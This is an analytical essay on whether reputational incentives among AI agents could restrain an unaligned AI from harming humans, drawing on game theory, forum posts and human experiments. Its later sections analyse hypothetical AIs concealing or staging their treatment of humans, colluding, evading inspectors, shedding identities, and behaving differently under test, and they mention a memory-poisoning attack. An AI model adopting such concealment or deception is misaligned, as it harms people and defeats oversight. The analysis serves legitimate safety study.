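# When Reputation Among AI Agents Stops Protecting Humans

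## How reputation among AI agents could protect humans

Reputation-based protection is the idea that a powerful AI might treat humans well, even if it doesn't care about them, because it expects other powerful agents to respond to its treatment of humans. The idea belongs to the study of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people want, and it assumes that alignment has failed. Its advocates argue that an AI with humans in its power may have peers, either other AI systems on Earth or civilisations elsewhere, and that if it hopes to trade with them, or at least to avoid fighting them, it has reason to care what they think of it.

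Suppose an AI, the actor, runs the farms, power grid and police of a region where ten million people live. It could clear the people off their land to build data centres. They cannot stop it, and they have nothing it needs. But the actor buys its chips from a second AI, which runs the factories and can find out what happened to the people. The second AI is a capable observer, meaning an agent that can learn how the actor treats humans and respond in ways that benefit or harm the actor. It might raise its prices, demand payment in advance or stop selling. If the actor expects to lose more from this than it would gain from the land, it leaves the people alone.

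The actor needs no kindness for this to work, only foresight and ordinary self-interest. The observers have to do rather more.

### Why the response has to come from a third party

Direct reciprocity means that I help you now because you may help me later. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a rule for when it can sustain cooperation. The chance that the same two individuals meet again must exceed what the helper loses divided by the benefit of being helped. If the helper loses 1 and the help that comes back is worth 4, the chance must be above one in four. Nowak adds that both individuals must be able to provide help, and humans fail this condition. If what they can return is worth zero, even the certainty of meeting again does not make up for what an AI agent loses by helping them. Retaliation does not solve the problem. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won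 the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so it works only for a player whose defection hurts the other player.

In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the recipient returns the help. Sigmund (2012) words the bargain as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours", and admits that this promise seems even more suspect than the direct one. The best-known explanation for why a stranger would return the help is reputation. Those who help become known for it, and others prefer to help them. Nowak's rule for this case has the same form as before, except that the chance of knowing someone's reputation replaces the chance of meeting again. The rule doesn't require the recipient to give anything back, and people do give to charities that will never give to them.

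In the standard version of these models, pairs form at random and whoever receives help in one encounter may give it in another, but humans in an AI's power are always recipients. Whether kindness to permanent recipients earns an AI a good reputation depends on the social norm. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a norm into an action rule, for how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, for how each action changes the reputation of whoever took it. A reputation system among AIs could work perfectly with an assessment rule that covers only conduct toward other AIs, so the observers need some reason to count conduct toward humans.

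### Three routes to a response

Suppose a shopkeeper hears that an applicant for a cashier job used to short-change a blind customer. Even if the shopkeeper can see well and doesn't care about the customer, the story is useful because the shopkeeper won't always be watching the till. In the same way, an observer can treat an actor's conduct toward humans as information about how the actor would treat the observer. We call this the **evidence route**. The actor's dealings with humans are a sample of how it behaves toward someone it can safely cheat.

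The evidence route does not require the observing AI to care about humans. This makes it the most ambitious version of the argument, since it could in principle protect people even if no AI were aligned. It does require an AI's conduct toward humans to be diagnostic, meaning that the conduct changes a rational observer's estimate of how that AI treats its peers.

On the **norm route**, an observer penalises mistreatment of humans because it values humans or follows a rule against mistreating them. Similarly, a customer might stop going to a butcher who beats his dog, because the customer cares about dogs or follows a rule against cruelty. The meat is as good as ever, and the customer does not expect a beating. The norm route requires that some observers already have such values or such a rule. Advocates usually look for these observers among AIs that another species succeeded in aligning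 with itself.

On the **precedent route**, an observer opposes mistreatment of humans because it fears it could be the next victim. An AI that is stronger than humans but weaker than some future rival might not want it to become normal for the strong to take what the weak have. For a similar reason, tenants sometimes oppose the eviction of a neighbour they dislike. Even if they have nothing more to learn about the landlord's character, they worry that a landlord who can evict one household without cause can evict any household, and so can whoever buys the building next.

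An observer may have two or three of these motives at once, but one can be absent while another remains. If the chip-making AI already knows for certain that the actor will deal fairly with it, it learns nothing more about that from how the actor treats humans, but it still has a reason to object if it values humans. An observer so strong that it fears nobody has no reason to worry about precedent, but it might still want to know whether its supplier cheats.

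### Who has made the argument

Most versions of this argument come from open letters and forum posts, and several address the AI itself, in the hope that a future system will read them. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) traces such appeals back to 2007, when J. Storrs Hall used the preface of a book on machine conscience to urge future AIs to keep the consciences humans had given them, arguing that a conscience helps an AI build cooperation with other AIs. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, warns that other AIs may see seizing human possessions as a violation of property rights, and calls sustaining human life a "powerful trust signal" to prospective collaborators. One commenter, writing as an AI that wants only to produce squiggles, raised a good question that calling this a signal does not answer: why would other unfriendly AIs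 trust it any less for what it did to humans?

Darklight's *Why there is hope for an alignment solution* tries to supply the missing step. It argues that if an older and stronger intelligence wanted to know whether a newcomer plays a cooperative strategy, the newcomer's behavior toward the weaker creatures around it would be strong evidence. The newcomer could not hide having killed them by recreating them before anyone arrived, Darklight argues, because light from Earth would carry the record outward. Darklight also concedes that the essay sounds more confident than Darklight really is.

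Another forum essay calls the policy "preserve progenitors", the progenitors being the species that built the AI. Its author argues that the AI does not know whom it will meet and cannot reverse an extinction, while keeping people alive takes few of its resources, so restraint is an easy way to guard against a reputation for ruthlessness. The author acknowledges that observers may learn almost nothing from a gesture that takes so little, and has no strong reply to the worry that an AI could fake evidence of contented humans with fewer resources than it would need to keep real humans contented. The essay offers a respite that depends on circumstances and may not last. Its author does not consider even that likely, and warns against relying on it.

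Two proposals would have humans try to create the norm. James Miller and avturchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, suggest broadcasting a message to warn possible alien listeners about AI from Earth. The message could include a rule that each side treats the other's AI more favourably if it treated its creators well. It is also meant for future AI systems, which would have the text in their training data and could not rule out that someone had received it. Miller and avturchin say only that sending it might benefit humanity. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes a harsher rule, under which humanity would commit in advance to fight or otherwise penalise any superintelligence not aligned with the civilisation that made it. Its author is fairly sure of the logic but doubtful about carrying it out. Radio signals from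 Earth stay legible for a few hundred light years, and the plan needs a range of millions or billions.

The argument is easiest to check in a forum post about a chain of alien civilisations. B discovers the weaker A, then C discovers B, then D discovers C, and so on. At each meeting the stronger side can be selfish, in which case it gets 3 and the weaker side gets 0, or generous, in which case both get 2. A civilisation in the middle of the chain has two such meetings, first as the stronger side and then as the weaker. If all are selfish, it gets 3 and then 0. But if each civilisation treats a weaker one as that one treated the one below it, a generous civilisation gets 2 both times, for a total of 4, while a selfish one still gets only 3. This version belongs to the norm route because it requires the civilisations to share a rule, but not to care about the weak.

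With the same numbers, if a stronger civilisation turns up only with probability *p*, generosity yields an expected 2 + 2*p* and selfishness a certain 3, so generosity is better only when *p* is above one half. The post's author assumes that *p* is very high. Universal selfishness is also stable, because a generous civilisation among selfish ones gets 2 and then 0, less than the 3 it could have had. The author expects agents to move to the better arrangement over time, but it is hard to see why they would, since an actor deciding today what to do with humans cannot tell which rule the strangers follow.

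Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* collects around 40 arguments, many of them of the Pascal's wager type, in which a small probability of an enormous loss justifies a small sacrifice. The sacrifice would be a millionth of the AI's resources, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would be the energy of 100,000 stars. Turchin estimates that publishing the text raises humanity's chances of survival by something on the order of 1 per cent, and is the only one of these writers to put a number on the effect.

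### The opposing case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* they argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything humans have, just as a man can take eggs from a hen in his barn without anyone who sees it thinking he is a thief. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* they describe a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because mechanics can check, and cheats everyone else. He could keep an excellent reputation among mechanics. Reputation-based protection can fail in four main ways. One AI, or one group acting as one, may be so strong that no other agent's response matters to it (dominance). AI systems may coordinate, openly or tacitly, to take from humans and not penalise one another for it (collusion), which *A Common-Sense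 Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* discusses. Observers may also see everything and not respond, as with the hen, because they don't learn anything from what happens to humans, care about it or feel threatened by it. Finally, agents may learn each other's dispositions by reading source code, internal states or weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI behaves), so that they no longer need to judge each other by conduct (code inspection).

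### What counts as collapse

The protection collapses when an actor would gain more by treating humans badly than it would lose in reputation. Suppose the land in the earlier example is worth 10 to the actor, and the chip maker's goodwill is worth 15. If the goodwill at stake drops to 12, the incentive is weaker but still sufficient. If it drops to 9, the protection collapses, even though the chip maker still disapproves and the actor would still lose its goodwill.

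Even if the reputational incentive collapses, people may come to no harm, because the actor may have other reasons to spare them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models several for an AI that gives human welfare no weight. If humans can flee to a rival AI, their ruler takes less so that they stay. If they cannot flee, a patient ruler still leaves them something, because ruined people produce less to take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity may pay in advance for goods not yet produced, since humans can threaten to produce only what they need to subsist. Humans do worse in each successive case, but in Thompson's model the worst outcome occurs only if they can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also short-sighted. These reasons all depend on humans making something the AI wants, which the ten million people in the example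 do not. An AI might need a different reason to spare them, such as the slight regard for human welfare that *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats as a possible ground for sparing humanity.

Even an intact incentive secures only the treatment that observers check for and respond to. If the chip maker checks only whether the ten million are alive, the actor can move them into a guarded camp, build on the land and keep its supplier.

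## When treating the powerless well works as a signal

Biologists have two main explanations for why an individual can gain by helping someone who will never return the favour. Onlookers may give up something of their own to reward the helper, or they may choose the helper as a partner because they expect to benefit themselves. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. The difference matters a great deal for humans in an AI's power, because only the first explanation requires observers to sacrifice something on the humans' account.

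### Rewarding those who help

Indirect reciprocity is the version in which helping requires a sacrifice. Its threshold for how widely reputations must be known goes back to *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), and a short calculation explains it. Suppose the helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*. Everyone helps a stranger unless they know that the stranger has refused others, and they learn of such refusals with probability *q*. A player who always helps loses *c* and gains *b* each round. A player who never helps loses nothing and still gains *b* with probability 1 − *q*, from anyone who doesn't know about the refusals. Helping does better if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

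With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the helper nets 3. If half the strangers know the record, the refuser gets 2, less than the helper. If only one in ten know it, the refuser gets 3.6, more than the helper.

Nowak and Sigmund had their players use image scoring, a rule under which a player's score rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. Roberts and colleagues explain that the rule breaks down because a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses points, just like a player who refuses out of greed. Players can protect their scores by helping everybody, including cheats, but that rewards cheating, and cooperation can collapse. Later theorists repaired the rule by letting players refuse to help cheats without hurting their own reputations. One such rule, stern judging, performed best when theorists compared many strategies.

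The repair is bad for humans because a person who has nothing an AI wants can't build up a record of helping AIs. An observer who looks only at records will have trouble telling such a person from a cheat, so an AI can refuse to help that person at all and keep its good reputation. Some models include players who would help but lack the means, whom biologists call phenotypic defectors. These players make cooperation in the models more stable because they keep the others in the habit of refusing non-helpers. Humans could stabilize cooperation among AIs in the same way, by being the ones everybody refuses to help.

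A norm could make an exception for those who cannot help others, as many human norms do, but that is the norm route again. Roberts and colleagues doubt that indirect reciprocity explains even ordinary gifts to charity, since donors don't ask whether the recipients have given to anyone.

### Picking a good partner

Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, argued that if individuals differ in generosity and can choose whom to work with, they may compete to be generous so that the best partners choose them. For example, a farmer who wants to share a harvester might pick the neighbour who once borrowed a widow's plough and returned it cleaned and oiled. The farmer would do this to get the harvester back in good condition, rather than to reward the neighbour.

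This is the model behind the evidence route. It suits humans better than indirect reciprocity does because the observer gives nothing up by choosing well and doesn't need to ask whether the humans deserved to be treated well.

But the help need not benefit the recipient. Roberts and colleagues mention people who contribute to a shared project when their contribution can make no difference to it, apparently because they want to be seen contributing. In the model in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001), a signal can work equally well whether it helps others, harms them or does neither. People have shown off their strength by bullying, and their wealth by destroying property at feasts.

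Gintis and colleagues do give reasons to expect kind signals to win out. The main one is that whoever benefits the group most may also be the most useful ally. Another is that observers may prefer allies who have already done them some good. In both cases the observers belong to the group that benefits, but humans in an AI's power aren't the ones choosing allies. An AI that wanted to impress the chip maker with an expensive gesture could overpay for chips, which would give the chip maker money as well as information. Sparing humans therefore has to show the chip maker something that overpaying doesn't, most likely how the AI behaves when the other side can't hit back. A later section discusses whether an AI's conduct toward humans predicts its conduct toward its peers.

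### What keeps the signal honest

Suppose that some AIs are trustworthy partners and others are not, and that an AI which treats humans well wins the custom of its peers. Let that custom be worth *G* to a trustworthy AI and *G*′ to an untrustworthy one, and let good treatment cost them *c* and *c*′. Observers can rely on good treatment as a signal when two things hold:

- *G* > *c*, so that a trustworthy AI gains by treating humans well;
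- *G*′ < *c*′, so that an untrustworthy AI loses by it.

Game theorists call the result a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of agent act differently and so reveal which kind they are. If the upper line fails, even trustworthy AIs don't bother to treat the powerless well, and if the lower line fails, untrustworthy AIs copy the trustworthy ones.

An older theory, the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, says signals are honest because they are a burden. Only a very fit peacock can bear such a large tail. Roberts and colleagues reject this reading. A signal can be a heavy burden and still be useless if sending it is equally worthwhile for everyone. It can also be reliable without burdening the honest agent at all. In the model of Gintis and colleagues, an honest equilibrium survives when *c* is zero or even negative, provided *c*′ is high enough.

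Differences in patience are one reason why treating humans well might benefit one AI and not another. *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, by Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, uses a repeated game in which two partners trade favours, and a cheat takes one favour and then gets nothing more. Suppose doing a favour takes 11 points from the giver, receiving one is worth 15, and the partners expect ten rounds. An honest AI gains 4 points a round, or 40 in all, while a cheat gains 15 and loses the partner. If each AI must give up 20 points to treat humans well before it can get a partner, the honest AI ends up 20 ahead and the cheat 5 behind. Any sacrifice between 15 and 40 points would be worthwhile only for the honest AI. If the partners expected only two rounds, however, honest dealing would bring in just 8 points, and the honest AI would not give up 20 either.

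Good treatment of humans doesn't distinguish a patient cheat from an honest AI. If the cheat knows that the tenth deal will be the last, it can trade honestly nine times for 36 and then take 15, for a total of 51. It gains more from a good reputation than the honest AI does, so it will treat humans at least as well. Observers can infer from this treatment that the actor expects to be in business for a while, which is useful but won't help them at the tenth deal.

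An AI's goals could also affect how much it gives up by sparing humans. One that gives human welfare even a little weight gets something back from sparing them, while one whose only goal is to cover the planet in data centres loses out on every hectare it leaves them. An AI also gives up more by leaving humans alone if it could extract a great deal from them, but this difference may have little to do with character. If an AI spared farmland because its data centres run better in the Arctic, observers who know this should give it no credit.

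Gintis and colleagues model signalling in a whole group. Each observer allies with one member, who gains *s* from the alliance. If a share *p* of the group is trustworthy and only those members signal, the observers divide their alliances among them, and each signaller gains *s*/*p*. The signal is honest when *c* < *s*/*p* < *c*′. If *s* = 6, *c* = 10 and *c*′ = 30, this holds only when between 20 and 60 per cent of the group is trustworthy. At 80 per cent, each signaller gains 7.5, less than the 10 it gives up to signal. At 10 per cent, each signaller gains 60, so cheats start signalling too, even though they give up 30 to do it.

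Observers must also have a reason to check. Checking is worthwhile, roughly, when the advantage of a good ally over a bad one, multiplied by the share of bad ones, outweighs the effort it takes. In a population of AIs that nearly all deal fairly with one another, a selfish observer would have little reason to find out how any of them treated their humans.

The practice would also be hard to start. As long as signalling requires some sacrifice, a group in which nobody signals and nobody looks for signals is also stable. An AI that spared its humans in such a group would make the sacrifice and get no credit. Gintis and colleagues suggest that a run of chance events might move the group to signalling, or that the signal could begin as something honest agents want to do anyway. In that second case *c* is negative, and the signalling equilibrium is the only stable one. So if a few AIs liked having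 humans around and were also known for fair dealing, the rest might learn from them to see good treatment of humans as a sign of honesty.

### What people do when others can choose them

The standard experiment on competitive altruism comes from Barclay and Willer (2007), *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. Adults in pairs could each donate 0 to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations before paying them out to the pair. A newcomer then joined one of the two for another game. In one condition, the newcomer knew nothing about the donations and was paired at random. In another, the newcomer knew about the donations but was still paired at random. In the third, the newcomer knew about the donations and could choose a partner. According to Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, people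 donated more only when the newcomer could choose. The newcomers chose the most generous people more often. Barclay also found that people grew more sceptical of generosity when a faker stood to gain a lot from it.

Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues ran a version with chimpanzees, in which two animals offered grapes to a third that could accept only one offer. The probability that a chimpanzee's last offer in a session was higher than its first was 0.57 with a rival and 0.37 without one. The total offered was about the same either way. The chimpanzee that chose also ate the grapes, so this is closer to overpaying for chips than to sparing the powerless.

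In both experiments the generosity went to someone with a part in the game. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) used receivers who could do nothing, workers from an earlier study who had no decisions to make. The other participants were 2,253 people recruited online. One player had 50 cents and could split it evenly with a receiver or keep 45. If the player kept 45, a third party with another 50 cents could give the receiver up to 45 of it. Afterwards a bystander played a trust game with one of these third parties. The bystander could hand over up to 30 cents, the experimenters tripled the sum, and the third party decided how much to give back.

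When bystanders could choose between two third parties who had spent different amounts on help, they picked the more generous one in 63 of 65 cases. This was a good choice, because third parties who had spent more on the helpless receiver also gave back more in the trust game. The result is strong evidence that people, or at least selfish ones, will use kindness to the powerless to pick a partner.

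The other results are weaker. Third parties spent about 5 cents more on help when a bystander would know about it, and about 8 cents more when the bystander could also choose. The 3-cent difference may be due to chance, so Batistoni and colleagues did not reproduce the extra generosity Barclay had found. They suspect the prize was too uncertain. Barclay's winners entered the new game with a fresh sum of money, while theirs got only what the bystander chose to give them. Half the bystanders also got at least one question about the rules wrong, though the link between help and trust was stronger among those who got them all right.

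Some third parties could not help the receiver but could pay to fine the unfair player. Bystanders picked the heavier punisher in 36 of 56 cases, a much weaker preference than they had for helpers. Barclay's earlier doctoral thesis (2005) also found that people tend to trust those who pay to punish free-riders, so punishing does earn some credit. But an AI that stops trading with one that mistreats humans is in the punisher's position, and other AIs might not give it much credit.

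All of these subjects were humans or other apes. People who are kind to strangers may well be honest with partners because both behaviors come from the same temperament, but nobody knows whether AIs have anything similar.

### The condition for restraint

The reputational loss that an actor weighs against its gain from mistreating humans has several parts. Let *n* be the number of capable observers, *q* the chance that each learns of the mistreatment, *d* the drop in its willingness to deal if it does, *b* the value to the actor of its dealings, and *c* the cost to the actor of treating the humans well. Good treatment pays when

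*n* × *q* × *d* × *b* > *c*.

In this example with made-up numbers, five AIs each have a 0.8 chance of learning of the mistreatment. Each AI's dealings with the actor are worth 20 to the actor, and an AI that learns of the mistreatment cuts them by half (*d* = 0.5). Mistreating the humans would save the actor 10 but lose it an expected 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 40, so it treats them well. With everything else fixed, the break-even value of *d* is 10 ÷ (5 × 0.8 × 20) = 0.125, or a cut of one eighth.

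| Term | Example | Break-even | What can take it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*, capable observers | 5 | 1.25, so two are enough | Dominance |
| *q*, chance each learns | 0.8 | 0.2 | Concealment, or an actor that can shed its identity |
| *d*, drop in willingness to deal | 0.5 | 0.125 | Collusion, indifferent observers, code inspection |
| *b*, value of each one's dealings | 20 | 5 | Dominance |

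Because the terms multiply, the protection disappears if any one of them is zero. Under dominance, many other agents may know and disapprove, but none of them counts as a capable observer. Collusion reduces *d* to zero among the colluders, and so does indifference. Code inspection removes only the part of *d* that comes from the evidence route.

With one observer that cuts off all dealings, *n* and *d* are both 1, and the condition becomes Nowak and Sigmund's *q* > *c*/*b*. The condition adds *d* to theirs, and *d* is the hardest term to estimate. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) has a very similar term, the probability that witnesses treat a failure to help somebody else as if it were a defection against themselves. In the model, this probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and Barclay leaves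 finding out when people really do this to future work.

The multiplication also rests on assumptions that may not hold. If the five observers all sell the same chips, the actor can lose four of them and buy from the fifth, so *b* has to be the value of what the actor can't get elsewhere. And if all five depend on one source of news, the expected loss is still 40, but the actor faces an 80 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 20 per cent chance of losing nothing, which might appeal to a risk-seeking AI.

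### Hidden and staged treatment

An actor can limit what observers know without changing their goodwill. If it hides the mistreatment well enough to lower *q* from 0.8 to 0.15, its expected loss falls from 40 to 7.5, and taking the land becomes worthwhile.

Barclay's 2025 model suggests that little would then be left to protect the humans. In the model, two partners trade favours, and when one is in danger of dropping out, the other can make a sacrifice to keep it in. Sometimes this is worth doing even in secret, because the rescuer wants the trade to continue. But the easier it is to find a replacement, the less the rescuer gains from helping in secret. In the extreme case, humans produce nothing the AI wants, so it has no trade with them to save, and nothing in the model would make it help them unseen.

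News can leak, and competition for partners may make it more reliable. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* reports an experiment in which players could pass on information about one another between rounds. Cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors did. If AIs behave similarly, *q* depends partly on how many honest AIs can see what happens and have someone to tell.

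Staging does more damage than hiding. Suppose an actor can stage a convincing display of contented humans for 2, while keeping real humans contented costs 10. Observers' goodwill is worth 40 either way, so the actor gains 38 by staging and 30 by being honest. Even an AI that always pays its suppliers would rather stage. Once observers work this out, they stop believing the display, and even an honest actor that spends 10 on its humans earns no goodwill for it. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite recent work on signalling that treats it as critical that a fake costs more than it brings in.

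Observers can deter fakes without catching every one. Staging saves the actor 8, so if exposure would lose it the 40, staging leaves it worse off on average once the chance of exposure passes one in five. If observers treat fraud as worse than open mistreatment and the loss is 80, that threshold drops to one in ten.

However, raising the stakes doesn't reliably help. In the condition for restraint, a larger *b* gives the actor more to lose, which favors the humans, but it also gives the actor more to gain from a convincing fake. Barclay's subjects in 2007 became more suspicious of generosity in this situation. If AI observers react the same way, *d* falls as *b* rises, and the two changes may cancel out.

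### Displays that are too cheap or too small

Turchin puts the resources needed to spare humanity at a millionth of the AI's total. That makes the condition for restraint very easy to meet, but it also makes sparing humanity a poor signal, because a treacherous AI can spare a millionth too.

The made-up example above has the same problem. An AI there gives up 10 by treating humans well, and the cheat in the repeated game gains 15 from its one deal. The cheat would therefore treat humans well and still come out ahead, so observers couldn't use good treatment to tell which AIs to trust. The sacrifice would have to exceed 15 to deter the cheat, and the larger it is, the greater the risk that honest AIs won't make it either. An advocate who wants the AI to be certain to spare humans needs the sacrifice to be small, but it must be large to impress observers. Both aims can be met only if trustworthy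 AIs give up little by sparing humans and the rest give up a lot.

Even if treating humans well proves nothing about an AI, it may still be worth doing, because failing to do it could count against the AI. Batistoni and colleagues found something similar. People who spent nothing on helping the receiver gave back less in the trust game than people who spent nothing on punishing the unfair player, so failing to help was a bad sign in a way that failing to punish was not. If all AIs that hope to trade treat their humans well, one that doesn't will stand out, and others may suspect that it doesn't plan to be around for long.

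The protection then depends on a belief that nobody tests, because no AI in such a world mistreats its humans. A world in which AIs think no worse of each other for mistreating humans, and so have no reason to avoid it, is just as consistent.

Even when the signal works, an actor may not need to keep many humans well to send it. In the example, keeping ten million people well costs 10. If the cost falls in proportion, keeping ten thousand well costs 0.01. An actor that can satisfy its observers with those ten thousand has no reputational reason to look after the other 9,990,000.

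How far this goes depends on what the observers know and want. An observer that knows there used to be ten million people will ask where they went, and one that values humans for themselves will care about each missing person. Competition could also push the number up. In Roberts's competitive altruism, observers compare actors with one another, so each actor has to do more than its rivals, and an AI that looks after a village would lose out to one that looks after a province. But this works only if the rivals keep competing over how many humans they look after. They could instead compete on cheap chips or prompt payment, which an observer with no interest in humans would probably prefer.

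### Letting the inspectors in

An actor that treats its humans well loses money if others can't tell, so it has a reason to let inspectors in. This may be the best answer to the problem of faking, because it puts pressure on dishonest actors as well. Suppose five AIs each hold a region, and their people's conditions rate 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. If all five keep inspectors out, observers can do no better than assume the average, 6, for each of them. The AI whose people are at 10 therefore gains by letting inspectors in. The average of the other four is now 5, so the one at 8 opens up too. The one at 6 follows, and then the one at 4, until only the worst still refuses. Economists call this unravelling, and it would mean that observers need not catch anybody hiding anything, because they could treat a refusal as an admission of bad treatment.

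Treating the powerless well works as a signal only if inspectors can go where they like and talk to whom they like, since an actor that chooses the itinerary can show them only the places where it treats the powerless well. An honest actor must also be able to open up without much harm to itself. An AI might refuse inspection because its region also contains its weapons or unreleased designs, and once observers accept that excuse from an honest AI, a dishonest one can use it too. Observers in another star system can't send inspectors in time, so they have to rely on records that the actor could have forged.

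It is also unclear what inspectors should look for. An AI much more capable than humans might need fewer resources to change people than to look after them. It could drug them, or raise them to want nothing beyond what they get. If it then let any visitor interview anyone in private, the people would truthfully say that they were happy.

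## Whether AI agents can hold a reputation

An inspector's report on an AI is useful only if observers know which AI it describes and can expect that AI to keep behaving the same way. We usually assume both with people. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that we can't do so with language-model agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, often with tools such as a browser or a bank account. They conclude that reputation cannot govern such agents, and that people should instead monitor them and limit what they can do.

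A low rating on Uber warns passengers about a driver and gives the driver a reason to improve, because Uber may remove drivers whose ratings fall too far. For a reputation to protect people in both ways, observers must be able to tell whose record they are looking at, and the actor must care how they will respond to it.

### Eight preconditions

Hu and colleagues draw on biology, economics and game theory to list eight things that must hold before a reputation can do both jobs.

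| Precondition | What it requires | Why language-model agents may fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The agent that earned the record is the one others meet later | Its parts can change while its name stays the same |
| Behavioral continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | A new prompt can change its character |
| Iteration | The same agents keep dealing with one another | A different agent may turn up under the old name |
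| Memory | The agent and the community both remember what happened | Its operator can wipe or edit its memory |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or hear about it reliably | It may behave differently when it expects a test |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad name hurts enough to change behavior | Its weights don't change when it loses business |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A fresh copy takes seconds to start |
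| Social learning | Others see what happens to cheats and learn from it | Each agent works from its own separate context |

Not all eight matter equally for humans in an AI's power. Behavioral continuity is essential on the evidence route, because an observer has no reason to examine an actor's past if that past doesn't help predict anything. On the norm route, the observer punishes cruelty because it values humans, so it doesn't need to predict anything, but it still has to identify the culprit. An actor that can easily change its name is therefore a problem on every route.

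AI agents may meet the condition of sensitivity to sanctions more easily than the list suggests. Hu and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the body, citing brain scans in which social exclusion activates a region that also responds to physical pain. But an AI only has to expect that it would end up with fewer chips if its supplier dropped it. It doesn't have to suffer from the loss or remember an earlier one, and it can form this expectation even if its weights never change.

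### Replaceable parts, personas, memory and copies

An agent consists of a model's weights, a prompt, a store of memories, some tools and the software that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name, so an agent may run on a different model from the one it used last week. Hu and colleagues compare such an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank until nobody could say whether it was the same ship. They also cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which means that two agents with different names may run on the same model.

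An agent's character can change even if its weights don't. In one study, telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Models can also drift away from their trained character during long, ordinary conversations, especially ones about philosophy or the user's feelings.

Hu and colleagues imagine a virtual jail in which someone adds a note to an agent's context saying that the agent has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may write contritely about what it has learned, but it loses the lesson once the operator clears the context. Memories stored outside the model last longer but are easy to tamper with. One attack, using only ordinary queries, planted false memories in agents with a success rate of 98.2 per cent.

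Copying makes it even harder for AI agents to hold a reputation. An operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical one. Someone else can query a trusted model many times, train an imitation on its answers and run the imitation for other purposes.

Engineers have started building registries to help agents decide whom to trust, but Hu and colleagues argue that these don't identify the program behind an agent's listing. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, attaches an agent's reputation to a wallet address, so an operator can replace the program behind the address and keep the good ratings. Google's A2A protocol uses Agent Cards, which developers write for their own agents, and deliberately hides an agent's inner workings. NANDA, a proposed index of agents, attaches trust to credentials and named endpoints. Others have suggested permanent identifiers like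 the tail numbers on aircraft. But unlike an agent's program, an airframe can't be replaced overnight without leaving traces, and an airline that modifies one has to get it certified again.

### Coming back under a new name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how cooperation is affected when players can change their names at will. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

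If players can't change their names, they can trust newcomers and punish only those who have cheated. A persistent cheat gets a payoff of 2 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest player gets 1 every round, so honesty is at least as good for anyone who expects to play at least two rounds. If players can change their names freely, the cheat can return as a newcomer each time and get 2 every round.

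In theory, players can still sustain cooperation with the rule that everyone defects forever once anyone defects. Under that rule, though, a single mistake, or one player who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that when such disruptions are possible, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers put up with bad treatment from established players until they have earned a good reputation.

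The actor in the earlier example would gain 10 by clearing ten million people off their land and lose an expected 40 in trade with five other AIs. If it can then reopen its accounts under a name nobody has heard of, and the five treat newcomers like old customers, its loss falls to zero and it takes the land. If each of the five instead overcharges newcomers by a total of 3 before trusting them, the new name costs the actor 15, more than the 10 it would gain, and it leaves the people alone. The actor can't lose more than it would take to replace its old name, however much that name was worth. The drawback is that an AI that has never harmed anyone also has to pay the 15 when it arrives.

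Renaming would be harder than this example suggests, because the land stays where it is and the five AIs could ask who now runs the region and how they got it. The actor might pretend to sell the region to a stranger, but an observer who distrusts strangers would distrust that sale too. Renaming would be more useful to an AI that defrauds people online and moves on than to one that rules a region.

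Friedman and Resnick suggest two other remedies. An entry fee lets players trust newcomers but keeps out those who can't afford it. A trusted organization could also issue each person a single pseudonym for each community, using encryption so that nobody can link it to the person's real name. This works because each person has only one body. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses how AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. An organization that promised one pseudonym per AI would have to decide whether a thousand copies of a model should share one pseudonym or get one each.

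### What agents do when they have a record

The 2026 experiments mostly leave out these problems by giving every player a fixed identity or a reliable record. They test whether agents respond to having a bad reputation, but not whether agents would find ways to shed it.

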